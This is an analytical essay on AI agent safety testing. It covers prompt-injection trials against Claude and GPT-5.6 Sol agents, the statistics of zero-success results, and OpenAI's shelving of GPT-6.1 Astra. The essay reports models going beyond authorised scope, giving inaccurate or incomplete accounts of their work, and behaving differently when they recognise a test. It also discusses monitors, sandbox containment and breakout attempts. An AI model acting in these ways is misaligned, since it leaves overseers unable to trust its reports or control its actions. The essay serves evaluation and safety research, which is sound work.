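Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test whether injected text could take over agents in Claude Code and Codex. The evaluation used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten runs of each. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data or enabling fraud. Anthropic reports the following rates, from which the counts for GPT-5.6 Sol can be worked out:

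| Model and mode | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The difference between 0% and 5.83% comes mainly from the models. The Claude models already resisted nearly every attack with permission checks bypassed. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. At that rate, if runs are independent, the three models would produce zero successes about one time in seven even without auto mode. The zeros are therefore little evidence that auto mode stopped any attacks. The harness made a visible difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, where successful attacks fell by about 69% between Full Access and Auto-review.

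Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, so Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model, not everything that might protect a user. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

The attacks had been tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, which isn't among the reported models. This makes the test fairly even-handed, but an attacker who could practise on the actual target would probably do better. The zeros also don't measure how well the harness catches out-of-scope actions that nobody planted, for which auto mode's published miss rates are as high as 81%.

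### What zero successes can show

A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each run independently has probability p of a successful attack, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

With n = 720, the bound is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of one scenario use the same attack on the same model, so their outcomes are probably similar. If they were always identical, the evaluation would contain only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%.

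The truth is somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ten runs each, the effective number of independent trials is roughly

`n_eff = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)`

A correlation of 0.5 gives 131 effective trials and a bound of about 2.3%. The Claude results give no estimate of this correlation because every outcome was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 successes could come from as few as five scenarios that usually worked or from 42 that each worked once, and a breakdown by scenario would show which.

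The difference is large enough to affect a decision. If an agent meets 20 such attacks in a year, a success rate of 0.4% gives about an 8% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 4% gives about 56%. The safer bound for anyone relying on the result is 4%. A tester could learn more from the same budget by running 720 different scenarios once each, provided they really differ. Even then, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, because attackers don't choose at random from the tester's scenarios.

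### Tests that the agent recognises

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. Suppose it goes out of scope in a share r of ordinary runs, recognises a share a of the tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate is then

`measured rate = (1 − a) × r`

An agent that misbehaves 10% of the time, but recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, would show a misbehaviour rate of 5% in testing. If the next version misbehaves 20% of the time but recognises three quarters of its tests, it would also show a rate of 5%.

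Test recognition is a practical concern with current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on whether the model respects Auto-review, whether it respects warnings, and whether it behaves differently because it suspects a test. The card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports similar results on most alignment evaluations but more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible, though a model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it.

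A high rate of risky actions in an obviously artificial test may also overstate the danger in ordinary work, because an agent that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may take risks it would avoid with real systems. AISI couldn't establish when its agents understood that their actions affected the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed.

More realistic tasks should reduce both errors. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Real requests are harder for an agent to recognise as tests, and they show how often problems arise in ordinary work, which the benchmarks of out-of-scope actions can't show. But real requests may include few of the rare situations that cause the worst damage, so the prepared scenarios are still needed.

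### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised scope without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying in scope or communicating about its work.

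The same model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain finds it difficult to balance persistence against staying in scope. An agent that pushes through obstacles is also more likely to look for a way around limits. A release test that rewarded only completed tasks would have counted this version as an improvement.

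OpenAI could have released the model and relied on the Codex harness to catch what it did wrong. Holding it back was the better choice if the tests were sound, since a harness misses some actions and doesn't ensure that the model's final report is true. But the company didn't announce the rates or the threshold the model had to meet, so outsiders can't judge how far short it fell.

That gap became more noticeable on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, it is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but without a published threshold nobody can check that OpenAI applied the same standard to both models. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó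 GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. For the gift-note job, the claim might be that the agent can't change production during the migration. The argument would be that it has one password, which works only on staging. The evidence would include a failed login to production with that password and a search of the laptop for other saved passwords. A sceptical reader would notice that "during the migration" excludes the later release, when the saved script runs with full permissions.

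OpenAI proposed applying this idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1. The paper says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A month earlier, the company had kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

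*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail. They require a document explaining how training discourages misaligned behaviour, how sandboxes contain the model, and how monitors detect problems. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must respond. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The guidelines also require tamper-proof records of agents' actions and checks on whether models recognise when they are being tested.

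The dissent report is probably the most useful part, because the people who want a run to continue aren't the best ones to find gaps in the case for continuing. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors and an oversight committee access to the documents, but the report is still an internal check because the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI had resumed training without live internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports. It no longer relies on sandboxing alone, and it continually sets teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the new containment. These attempts test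 the harness directly and could reveal flaws like the one behind the GitHub post.

On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, described a plan to extend such requirements to other developers. Each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models exceeded an agreed level of capability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. According to the summary, the proposal does not specify the capability level or what a developer would have to show to pass.
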